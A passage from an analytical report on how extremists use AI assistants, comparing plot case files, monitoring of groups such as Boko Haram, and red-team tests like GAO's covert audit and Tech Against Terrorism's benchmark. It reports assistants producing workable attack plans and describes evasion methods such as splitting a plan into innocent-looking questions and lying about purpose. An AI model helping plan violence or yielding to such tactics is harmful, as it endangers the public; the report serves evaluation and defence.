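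The researchers looked for operational use, meaning help with preparing an attack, and excluded propaganda. A plotter who used an assistant only to write a manifesto would fall outside the dataset. The geographical limit also excludes the cases in Singapore, Israel and New Delhi. These limits are reasonable for a study of European and North American plots, but eleven is not a count of all extremists worldwide who have used an assistant.

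The twelve plots were all violent, involved a chatbot, and had become public, but these similarities follow from how ICCT chose them. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes more informative similarities among plots in its own database. The plotters used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, and to picture the planned attack. They also used it to refine their tactics through conversation, which a search engine or a printed manual cannot easily match.

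Four of the seven people or groups in the table of better-known cases below were teenagers acting alone or apparently alone. This may reflect current terrorism more than AI, since lone attackers and small groups were behind most attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025, according to Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026). In every case where the assistant was named, it was ChatGPT. Plotters may simply be using the product they already know, so this does not show that ChatGPT is easier to misuse than its competitors.

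EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, according to Europol's report. ICCT's eleven plots cover a longer period and a larger area, so known AI use is still confined to a small part of terrorist activity. An exact percentage would be meaningless because the arrests include people suspected of offences such as financing or propaganda, and police do not publish the contents of every suspect's phone.

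The German broadcaster DW reported that extremists' use of AI was shifting from propaganda towards planning attacks. It supported its account of a surge by quoting Broekaert and Webber's analysis, published in Militant Wire, so the two accounts are not independent evidence of the increase. Reviews also repeatedly cite the same few incidents, especially Las Vegas.

### The cases compared

In this table, "not public" means the answer is not in the published accounts. The table includes the Singapore and Pirkkala cases because the people involved sought a text or may have.

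| Case | Text or guidance sought | Did the assistant refuse? | Who noticed, and when | What the provider did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, September 2024 | Text: an oath and a manifesto | No | Authorities, before an attack | Not public | Official finding, untested in court |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and purchases | Not entirely; it gave information and warnings | Police, after the attack | Worked with investigators | Strong for the questions, weak for their effect |
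| Israel, March 2025 | Unspecified guidance | Not public | Not public | Not public | Weak: a research group's account |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Guidance on explosives | Not public | Investigators, after the attack | Not public | Sworn allegation, never tested |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Guidance, possibly text | Not public | Police, after the attack | Not public | Good for AI searches, weak for the product |
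| New Delhi, November 2025 | Guidance on explosives | Not public | A research group, after the attack | Not public | Weak until investigators confirm it |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Unspecified help with planning | Not public | FBI, before an attack | Not public | Allegation, no charges at arrest |

The Singapore date is when the suspect was detained, and the Montreal date is when the suspect was arrested. Only the Pirkkala case led to a trial verdict, which depended on the boy's intent rather than on the answers he got from software. In the other cases, the attacker died, the authorities used a power that requires no conviction, or the public account is based on outside research.

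The column on providers is almost empty. Companies may have acted without announcing it, so these files are weak evidence of whether providers catch dangerous users. The best-known exception is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had noticed the suspect's account and banned it about eight months before the attack.

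### Why case files give a skewed picture

Investigators often learn of AI use only when they search a suspect's phone or computer, usually after an attack or an arrest. The case files therefore contain many people who went through with their plans or came close, but few who asked an assistant for help, got a refusal and gave up. People who gave up may have committed no crime that anyone noticed, and their conversations remain with the provider, if it kept them.

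Case files of attackers can make safeguards look much worse than they are. In an invented example, 100 people ask an assistant for help with an attack. It helps 10 and refuses 90, and 80 of those refused lose interest. The other 20 people go ahead. Police investigating those 20 would find that the assistant had helped half of them, although it had helped only one in ten of the people who asked. This distortion arises whenever people who are refused are more likely to drop out than people who get help.

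Case files also miss real misuse, so the true number of plots in which someone consulted an assistant is almost certainly higher than ICCT's count. An attacker can delete a conversation, use a borrowed account or destroy the phone. Police who already have a confession and the weapon may not spend weeks going through old chats, and a prosecutor has no reason to mention AI if it does not help prove the charge. Courts often restrict what the public can learn about minors, who make up a large share of the cases in the table.

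As more people use assistants for everyday questions, more attackers will also have used them, even if the assistants make no difference to the violence. Investigators have also learned to look for chat records since Las Vegas. Broekaert and Webber are probably right that use for planning rose in 2025, but the number of cases would have risen somewhat even if extremists found AI no more useful than before. Comparing the chats with ordinary web searches in the same files would help. If plotters now ask an assistant what they used to type into a search engine, the increase may mostly reflect a change in habit.

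News coverage adds to the distortion because reporters find a suspect's questions to ChatGPT more newsworthy than research in a library or on a website. When police release the chatbot questions without the rest of the browser history, the assistant can seem to have been the main source of information because it is the only one the public sees.

Even a complete chat log would not show what the attacker would have done without the assistant. To estimate that, investigators would need to compare the answers with what the attacker already knew, had read elsewhere, and then bought, built or changed. In Las Vegas, the soldier asked about explosives a day before he rented the vehicle. He may have relied on the answers, or he may have been checking a plan he had already made. In Palm Springs, almost four months of other preparation came between the research and the bomb.

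A persuasive case of uplift would show a plotter who got stuck while working from manuals and web searches, received a specific answer from an assistant, and overcame the problem by acting on it. Police could document that sequence from a seized computer and a provider's logs, but none of the public accounts of these seven cases contains it.

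## Monitoring of extremist groups and their use of AI

Organised groups rarely appear in the case files, which mostly concern people who acted alone. Most public evidence about groups comes from research institutes, charities and companies that monitor extremist channels and forums and report what they find. Some of these monitors also study material that police or soldiers have seized, such as laptops, but few outsiders see this material.

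Tech Against Terrorism runs one of the larger monitoring operations. Its staff check that a channel belongs to a terrorist group, collect what the channel publishes and notify the companies that host it, according to its *TCAP Transparency Report 2021-2022*. In one 30-day period, the organisation alerted platforms to 10,000 web addresses with terrorist content. Other monitors have less technical support. *Ctrl-F-Resist* (2026) describes interviews with 15 people from civil-society organisations that watch the far right online, only three of whom had a technical education. Monitors without that training can spot a new slogan at once but may struggle to judge whether an AI method that extremists boast about works.

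People who monitor extremist channels can easily find AI-made posters. Members' conversations with AI assistants, such as a request to explain a weapons manual, are in private accounts, so monitors see them only if someone posts them to the channel.

In an early example of a posted conversation, the founder of The Base, an American neo-Nazi group, published an exchange with ChatGPT in 2023 about creating a power vacuum. A US government briefing later included the exchange, which officials could read without access to his account. He chose what to publish, and readers cannot tell from the post what else he asked or whether any follower acted on the answer.

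### Tech Against Terrorism's findings of July 2026

On 1 July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism released the results of a test of 27 AI models and a count of publicly known cases in which people used AI as an "operational assistant" for terrorism, other extremist attacks or "mass violence". It counted more than 30 cases. According to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), they involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

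The release contains no monitoring data on groups linked to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. It does not divide the cases by group or give the period they cover. The organisation counted public cases, so its total has the same gaps as the case files. "Mass violence" can include attacks with no political motive. The deaths occurred in cases where someone used AI, but the AI did not necessarily contribute to them. McElroy reported on the same day that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell in New Delhi had used ChatGPT, but the release does not mention the cell.

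Much of what the press reported that month about the two networks came from other researchers. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) begins with the test and then collects several organisations' findings, some of which are better supported than others.

Propaganda is the best-documented extremist use of AI. DW describes it as the groups' main use of AI over the past three to four years, in the form of videos, memes, podcasts and disinformation. Monitors have copies of this material and can examine it directly, but they often cannot tell whether a group's media staff or an admirer made it. Translation is another common use. *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* (Blasiak, 2025) reports growing evidence that extremists have translated manifestos with AI.

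Groups have also published advice on using AI. In 2025, *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch, offered tips on using chatbots for religious messaging and online outreach. Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI* adds that the magazine warned readers against giving chatbots names and files. The articles are good evidence that the branch wanted its supporters to use AI and feared what a provider might learn about them, but they do not show how many readers followed the advice.

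The claim about technical help is much weaker. Researchers who studied the drones of JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, believe the group used AI to help modify them, according to DW. But the modifications alone do not establish whether the group learned to make them from AI or from another source.

A comparison of al-Qaeda and Islamic State in The Independent (Uganda) (2026) found that both movements' affiliates, media outlets and supporters use AI for planning, propaganda, recruitment and security. The comparison, written by a terrorism scholar, draws on the movements' propaganda, guides and strategic writings, as well as documented uses. Strategic writings are good evidence of what a movement hopes to do, but they can make a plan sound like an established practice.

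### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed account of a group using AI for attacks came from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted the 57 interviews in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

Boko Haram has two main factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. Former members said both used AI to get help with weapons, plan attacks, avoid detection and review what had gone wrong. They named six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Specialist units managed the accounts and paid subscriptions, questioned the assistants and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists ran training sessions for the Islamic State faction between 2023 and 2025, and one session drew around 30 to 50 leaders and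 selected fighters, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

Public monitoring had given a very different picture. According to a June 2025 GNET article on African groups, their use of AI was emerging, "with little sophistication", and the Islamic State faction used it to edit videos and written messages. The two accounts overlap in time, so a sudden change in the group's behaviour cannot explain the whole difference. More likely, the units had no reason to mention their questions on a public channel.

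The interviews also have weaknesses, because former members of an armed group may exaggerate what it could do or try to please the interviewer. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the assistants, so some interviewees may have been repeating what others told them. A former member might correctly report that the group's explosives became more powerful but mistakenly credit AI. Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Members of rival factions described similar events, which makes the interviews more credible. The providers could check part of the story against their records, but contacts outside Nigeria helped manage the user accounts, so the registered details might point to another country.

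Later summaries have overstated the study's findings. ICCT wrote that the study demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails". ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's more limited finding that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", and former members said the assistants sometimes refused. In August 2026, another GNET article credited findings about Islamic State and Boko Haram to both Tech Against Terrorism and Cambridge, without separating what each found.

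### Extremists and cybercriminals

A month before the July findings, GNET published *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, which compares extremists with people who use AI for hacking and fraud. In it, Neves and Emily Klein (2026) write that extremists in general remain "significantly behind" in the sophistication and scale of their AI use. Both work for Moonshot, an organisation that monitors online threats.

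Their strongest example of criminal use came to light in February 2026, when a small group of fairly unskilled hackers was found to have stolen hundreds of millions of Mexican government records with help from Claude and ChatGPT. Neves also cites two security companies: CrowdStrike, which found 89 per cent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, and Flashpoint, which found a 1,500 per cent rise in discussions of malicious AI use between November and December 2025. Moonshot saw extremists exchanging advice, teaching one another and looking for tools.

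The Mexican theft supports the comparison better than the percentages do. A growth rate is weak evidence of how common something is, and a one-month jump may come from a single busy forum. Neither company gives a comparable figure for extremists, so the ranking depends on the judgement of analysts who monitor both groups.

The July findings support that judgement on scale. Tech Against Terrorism counted about 30 cases, while the public dataset of AI-assisted hacking listed 289 reported attacks by mid-November. The counts use different criteria, but the gap is wide. Some of it must be due to hacking being more visible, since a hacked company has logs to examine and a reason to call in investigators. Neves also observes that AI companies' published misuse reports have focused on cybercriminals, which would make them look further ahead even if extremists were catching up.

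The evidence supports the finding less well on organisation. If the former Boko Haram members are right, the group had training, dedicated staff and paid accounts well before June 2026, which is more orderly than the scattered experiments Moonshot saw in many channels. But Boko Haram's units typed questions into ordinary assistants, whereas the Mexican hackers used AI to find weaknesses and build the tools for the attack. Extremists probably lag in technical skill, though some groups have organised their use of AI better than was apparent from their public channels.

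Extremists may also be able to buy AI tools that they cannot build themselves. Moonshot found sellers advertising AI tools for harassment and extortion in the Telegram channels of nihilistic groups, whose members pursue violence with little or no political programme. Some members of these groups also belong to cybercrime gangs. The advertisements do not prove that the tools work as promised, and one of the products was still in development.

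### Differences between movements

Extremist movements use the same software to make very different content. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares AI images and videos from Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks. In their images, jihadists mostly avoided gore, which might alert a platform's moderators, and depicting human faces, which Salafi Islam does not permit. They favoured lions, horses and masked fighters. The extreme right produced jokes and memes, many of which placed well-known attackers in cute or everyday scenes. Nihilistic communities also shared crude memes.

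A provider's filter that looks for weapons and blood would miss much of this material. A picture of a lion or of a man on a child's bicycle looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the reference. Written propaganda poses the same difficulty, since some readers may see a threat in a phrase that others take as a greeting.

Jihadist and far-right movements also talk about AI differently. According to Neves, some jihadist Telegram channels teach encryption and how to cope with AI surveillance. Islamic State supporters on Rocket.Chat, a messaging service that groups can run on their own servers, discussed models sold without safeguards. They were asking one another for advice, which is better evidence of interest than of skill. *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, an early analysis of 12 violent and non-violent far-right groups in four countries,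 found that the groups were exploring AI to get ahead of state efforts against extremism.

Moonshot found some of the most systematic sharing among sovereign citizens, who believe that the state's laws do not bind them. They posted links to their conversations, worked out together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. They mostly wanted legal arguments, and many have no connection to violence. Because they share their conversations, monitors can read the assistant's replies, which is rarely possible with other movements. Shared subscriptions make it harder for providers to restrict accounts, because one account may contain several people's requests, and closing it would cut off all of them.

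Some militants treat AI as an enemy. In June 2026 GNET described a rise in anti-technology violence, including attacks on data centres and a firebombing directed at Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A group that attacks data centres has a political reason to write its own communiqués, since it would be embarrassing to be caught using ChatGPT. Hostility to technology also has a long history among anarchists, who claim their attacks more often than any other movement, so they may include many of the people least willing to let an assistant write a claim. Their principles are still only weak evidence of what they do in private, because people often use technology they denounce.

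### How good the propaganda is and how far it travels

Extremist movements use their own slang and references, and members watching for infiltrators notice when a phrase is slightly wrong, even in fluent text. Most AI drafts therefore need editing by someone inside the movement, after which even specialists may be unable to tell them from texts that a member wrote unaided. AI images are easier to recognise, which may be why monitors write much more about images than about prose. No monitor appears to have published a confirmed example of a communiqué that an assistant drafted for an organised group.

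VOX-Pol found extreme-right images with many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. Automated accounts can inflate these numbers, and disgusted comments may count the same as admiring ones.

Engagement numbers also do not show what AI added. To measure that, monitors would need to compare the pictures with similar ones made by hand. AI probably increases the number of items more than the reach of any one item. A small media team can try 50 versions of a poster and see which one spreads. This helps less with a communiqué, which people usually read because of the attack it describes.

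### Where monitors and case files disagree

Monitors and case files both show people mostly using ordinary commercial assistants, most often ChatGPT. Neither source provides a well-documented example of an attack that would have been impossible without AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" in its July 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's director, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about how terrorists adopt technology in an article reporting the same test, *Guardrails Under Test*, but he thinks that reasoning should make people more worried about open-weight models.

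Sources disagree about what extremists mainly use AI for. In October 2025 Blasiak still judged most uses "explorative", and monitors' examples were mainly propaganda. But the plots that ICCT counted from 2025 onwards involved preparing attacks. Each kind of source tends to report the uses it can observe. Monitors see propaganda because groups make it to be noticed, while police search a suspect's phone for signs of planning and may ignore a folder of AI memes.

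Timing also explains part of the difference. Hadley notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so case files can miss a recent change that monitors already see in the channels. With Boko Haram, by contrast, the channels showed little while, by the former members' account, the training was already under way. The public learned of it only when Juelich found people willing to talk.

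The sources also describe very different users, from a commander with a trained unit and several paid accounts to a 16-year-old who asks questions at home. Hadley is more concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves than about groups, and most known plots fit that view. The Boko Haram interviews are a reason to pay attention to groups too, especially where nobody routinely examines phones for chat records.

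### Funders and visible channels

Many monitors depend on governments or technology companies for money. The Canadian government supported the launch of Tech Against Terrorism's content database in 2020, although the organisation paid for its July 2026 test itself. Hadley also runs QuantSpark, an AI consultancy, according to CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. GNET is the academic arm of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a technology-led non-profit that brings together more than 30 platforms (GIFCT, 2025).

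Funding can bias monitoring organisations in different directions. One that depends on counter-terrorism grants benefits when the threat looks serious, while one that relies on technology companies might hesitate to embarrass them. GNET has not obviously held back, since it published Neves's criticism of how AI companies report misuse. Readers can judge such influences better when they can check the evidence. MEMRI, a Washington institute, offers its full 117-page study of jihadists and AI to governments and the media on request, which makes it harder for other researchers to test its claim that the industry has done little.

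Monitors also lose track of groups when platforms act on their reports. A deleted channel can no longer recruit anyone, but its members may move to a private server that researchers cannot enter. A fall in public posts about AI could therefore mean that supporters lost interest or that they moved, and a rise might mean only that a monitor found new channels.

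## Controlled tests of whether assistants will help

Researchers who run controlled tests can keep every answer an assistant gives, including the refusals that monitors and case files mostly miss. Three tests published in 2026 have headline figures that look hard to reconcile, but much of the difference comes from how the testers counted. In one test, all four assistants helped; in another, eight out of ten did; and in the third, three in five models failed.

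### The US government's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out audits and investigations for the US Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the office how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies.

GAO chose two scenarios with help from experts: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to do economic damage. It randomly assigned two assistants to each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, labels the assistants platforms A to D and does not identify them.

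All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged sufficient for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Each plan included a method and a specific location in a major US city. Platforms A and B, which were given the bombing scenario, also proposed an exact date and time. For the grid attack, platform D suggested a season and platform C gave no timing. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the 12-hour figure does not predict how long a beginner would take.

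GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. The experts it consulted included the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). In an interview GAO produced, Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology and cybersecurity audits, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

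The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported for the Associated Press that investigators who visited the sites found high walls missing from one plan, and that one map showed roads in the wrong place. An attacker who scouted the location would probably notice such errors. Errors in technical instructions are harder for a beginner to spot, and a bomb squad commander may correct them without thinking while reading.

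According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", but did not test every step. The finding is therefore an expert judgement about written plans. It is still better evidence than a tester's impression that an answer looked dangerous, which is all many cheaper tests offer.

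All four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, responses that GAO's results table groups in a single row. In each case the investigators got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common.

One provider locked GAO's account, but only after its assistant had provided the information. Parts of a conversation with another assistant about the grid were erased, possibly by mistake. Both details come from Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by MS NOW. The lock suggests that at least one provider's systems could recognise the conversation or the user as dangerous. It came too late to keep the plan from the user, but a late lock can still be useful if someone at the company investigates the account before an attack.

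### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

Representatives of one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the office. By their count, a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. In the interview that FedScoop quotes, Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", although the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted.

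Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate. A person can divide a plan into questions that each look innocent, so the answers may be harmful only when combined. A company that reviews them one at a time would then find very little wrong, even though an investigator who put them together would have a plan.

The companies also complained that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. GAO partly accepts the point. In the web summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, it writes that the information "wasn't new" and that the assistants' contribution was to turn it into workable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". This account of uplift is plausible, since assistants are good at collecting and arranging scattered material. But the "weeks or months" figure is only an estimate, because GAO did not ask a second team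 to produce the same plans by ordinary research.

Google and OpenAI objected that the investigators had used older models, and all four companies said they had since improved their products. The objection is reasonable, since about six months passed between testing and publication, but it applies to almost any published test because companies replace models faster than auditors finish reports. Walsh acknowledged the companies' assurances but told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. The companies could have responded more convincingly by repeating the scenarios on their newer models and publishing the results. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News, though Anthropic said it could not verify them.

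Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The company says it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. This defence is reasonable but limited, because attackers can lie about their purpose as easily as auditors can. The later layers would have to catch them, and a test that ends when the assistant answers gives those layers little time to work.

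SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account. The company considers such accounts lower-risk and moderates them under different rules. But a payment is better evidence of a user's identity than of their intentions, and former Boko Haram members said their group's units also paid for subscriptions.

Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models as well. GAO ran each assistant once, on one scenario, and Walsh told reporters that this was not "a statistically significant sample". Two assistants were not tested on the bombing scenario and two were not tested on the grid scenario, so the results cannot rank the products or give a failure rate for any of them. They do show that a persistent user could get a plan out of each one that spring.

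### Tech Against Terrorism's test of more than 130 models

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a much broader but shallower test, which gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. In some requests, the user openly admitted to being a terrorist who wanted to cause mass harm. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

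A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's benchmark or if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". The second rule is defensible, because someone who wants instructions for a massacre may need only one good answer. But it groups a model that gave one such answer in hundreds of requests with a model that answered nearly everything.

The scores covered almost the whole scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after someone modified it to stop refusing, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026). Users can alter open-weight models in this way, but not ChatGPT or Claude. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024. The drop in its score shows that it became willing to answer, but not that its answers would work.

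CBS News applies the three-in-five figure to all the models tested, while Anadolu Ajansı applies it to models whose safeguards had been removed. Anadolu cites CBS as its source, so the CBS version is safer to rely on. But if many of the 130 models are altered copies, the failure rate describes the models people can download more than it describes popular assistants.

Other headlines about the test claimed more than its pass mark supports. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figure as 60 per cent in the article but rounds it up in the title. *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (McElroy, 2026) calls such advice likely, but a model can fail this test while refusing almost every request.

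The results of the organisation's July and October tests are not directly comparable. *Yapay zekâ modellerine terör güvenliği testi* (Demirel, 2026), a Turkish report from July, describes a test in which 27 models gave usable information in answer to about a third of terrorism-related queries. It does not name the testers, but the date and the number of models match the organisation's July test. The July figure is a share of answers, whereas the October figure of three in five is a share of models, so the difference does not show that assistants became worse.

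### "Killer apps" and simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on *Killer apps*, a study of younger users. The center's researchers posed as Irish and American 13-year-olds on ten popular assistants in November and December 2025. They ran nine scenarios, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations, with two prompts each, according to AI CERTS's *Chatbots and Dual-Use Threat Mitigation After Killer Apps Report*. The simulated teenager first showed signs of distress and an interest in past violence, then asked about targets and weapons. The researchers scored 720 answers, 72 from each assistant.

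*Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (SOFX, 2026) reported that eight of the ten assistants gave practical help. Perplexity assisted in every answer and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Snapchat's My AI refused 54 per cent of the time and Claude 68 per cent. Claude was the only assistant that reliably shut down violent plans, according to Hart's *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study* (2026).

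"Eight of ten" therefore refers to assistants that usually helped. Even Claude failed to refuse about a third of the requests. Under Tech Against Terrorism's rule, an assistant fails if it gives one complete answer, so the number might well have been higher than eight. The campaign group's head, Imran Ahmed, said the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal".

That standard makes sense for a child who has just expressed a wish to hurt people, but a tourist or a hunter could have asked some of the final questions. The study is a better test of whether an assistant connects a question with what the user said a few minutes earlier than of whether assistants make attacks easier to carry out, because an address or a general fact about weapons can count as assistance even if it is easy to find elsewhere.

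In response, Meta said it had put a fix in place, and Google and OpenAI said they had since released newer models. The researchers had finished testing about three months before they published.

### Tests of extremist writing

GAO and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested whether assistants would help with attacks, but not whether they would help write manifestos or communiqués. According to Anadolu, the October test included requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, so its overall score combines different kinds of request. Much of the evidence on writing alone is older.

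In 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, could imitate extremist writing, including attackers' manifestos, when given only a few examples. Their study, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, predates ChatGPT by two years and is now mainly of historical interest.

Gabriel Weimann and colleagues compared several kinds of extremist request in *Generating Terror*, published in CTC Sentinel in 2024. They collected 2,250 answers from five assistants while trying to get round the safeguards, and succeeded about half the time. They succeeded most often with polarising or emotional content and much less often with attack planning. Companies have since replaced all of those models, but one reason for the difference still applies. Angry political writing resembles much legitimate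 speech, so an assistant that refused all of it would also refuse novelists, campaigners and history students.

XGUARD, a benchmark that Vadivel Abishethvarman and colleagues released in 2025, rates rhetoric and instructions on the same scale. It contains 3,840 prompts drawn from real material such as social media posts and news. The researchers gave the prompts to six models and graded each answer from 0 (no danger) to 4 (most dangerous). They also tested two simple defences and plotted the results as an "attack severity curve", which shows how failures are spread across the levels.

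This kind of grading can distinguish two assistants that fail equally often and would get the same score on a pass-or-fail test. One may write slogans but never give instructions, while the other gives instructions in a tenth of its failures. A company would want to fix the second one first. However, the grades depend on where the researchers set the boundaries between them, and a fluent manifesto that moves thousands of readers might do more harm than useless instructions with a higher grade.

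None of these results measures whether the writing persuades anyone. Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested this with foreign propaganda articles in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). About 24 per cent of Americans who had read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original articles and nearly 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Tests of refusal lack this baseline comparison with human-written text. But the original articles came from covert state campaigns aimed at the general public, while a militant communiqué has to convince a much smaller and more suspicious audience.

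### How scoring choices produce the headline

The tests differ in who asked, what they asked for and what they counted as a failure.

| Test | Method | What the testers counted | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, spring 2026 | Investigators kept trying for up to 12 hours | A plan judged workable after expert checks | Four of four assistants produced one |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Hundreds of requests to each model | One complete answer on mass casualties, or a score below 90 | Three in five of more than 130 models failed |
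| *Killer apps*, late 2025 | Researchers posed as 13-year-olds | Practical help in most answers | Eight of ten assistants helped |
| XGUARD, 2025 | 3,840 prompts based on real posts and news | Danger on a scale from 0 to 4 | A severity curve for each of six models |

A test's failure rate can vary greatly depending on whether testers count answers or assistants. Suppose they send 100 requests to each of ten assistants. Four refuse every request, five give one complete and dangerous answer each, and the last gives 45. Fifty of the 1,000 answers are dangerous, a failure rate of 5 per cent. If one dangerous answer is enough to fail an assistant, six of the ten fail, a rate of 60 per cent.

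If the testers remove the worst assistant, the share of dangerous answers drops from 5 per cent to about half of 1 per cent, because only 5 of the remaining 900 answers are dangerous. But the share of assistants that fail hardly changes, going from six out of ten to five out of nine. A parent choosing an assistant for a child would learn more from the individual scores than from either rate.

Counting everything short of a refusal as help overstates how often assistants help, because an assistant may agree to a request and then produce something vague, wrong or useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed that earlier scoring methods often overstated how well people could get round safeguards, because they gave credit for answers with little useful content. Some techniques that made a model more willing to answer also made its answers worse.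 Counting refusals can also miss harmful help, since an assistant may open with a disclaimer and then answer in full, or refuse one question after answering those that led up to it.

Large tests produce more answers than people can easily read. Running XGUARD's prompts once on six models produces 23,040 answers, which would take one person 384 hours to read at a minute each. Researchers therefore often use another model to score them. A model applies the same instructions quickly and cheaply, but it can mistake a confident tone for correct information. Readers without specialist knowledge make the same mistake. GAO could use experts because it had only four plans to check.

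The number of attempts may matter more than any other choice in a test's design. If an assistant complies with 1 per cent of attempts, a test that tries each request once will show a failure rate of about 1 per cent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. They rarely are, because people learn from each refusal and a provider may notice the repeated requests and step in. GAO's method is closer to what a patient attacker would experience than a single-attempt test, which better represents a curious or impulsive user.

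### Uplift, intent and detection after the answer

To measure uplift, testers would need to give similar people the same task, let some use an assistant, and restrict the others to search engines and published material. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND ran such a test on planning biological attacks in a 2024 study. Plans from teams with an assistant were not significantly more viable than plans from teams with only the internet. The models dated from 2023, so the finding is weak evidence about current assistants, but the design would suit GAO's scenarios. Listing answers that an assistant should have refused cannot replace this kind of test, because some of those answers may be easy to find with a search engine.

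Testers also differ from attackers in ways that could skew the results in either direction. GAO's investigators were professionals who faced no risk of arrest and had good reason to continue after a refusal. Some real attackers would give up sooner or worry about who was reading. Others would have months to work, knowledge of their own and more than one assistant to try. In the October test, the testers openly presented themselves as terrorists, which few people planning an attack would do. Helping such a user is a serious fault in a model, but a model that refuses may still help someone with a plausible cover story.

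Another weakness of a test made up only of dangerous requests is that an assistant can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Such an assistant would be useless to a journalist checking a claim of responsibility or a teacher preparing a lesson on terrorism. Testers can correct for this by including harmless requests that use the same vocabulary, and reporting how often the assistant refuses those as well as how often it helps with dangerous ones.

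Most tests also end when the model answers, before a provider would have finished reviewing the account. A classifier may flag a conversation while it is under way, but staff may not read it until hours or days later. Those reviews may not happen at all when researchers run a model on their own computers or send requests from a known research account. Whether the model helps or refuses, the result does not show whether a provider would have noticed a real user who made the same request or restricted their account.

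Future covert tests could cover this stage with fairly little extra work. Testers could leave their accounts open for a few weeks after getting an answer, keep using them normally, and record when any warning, suspension or ban came. They would also need to arrange in advance for the provider to tell them whether staff had considered a referral, because users cannot see that from their accounts. GAO's locked account is one observation of this kind, from one assistant.

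## How providers detect misuse and decide to restrict an account

A provider can act on a conversation at several points after the assistant has answered or refused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published an outline of how they do this. The outlines are general, and few of their examples concern violent extremism.

### What the usage policies forbid

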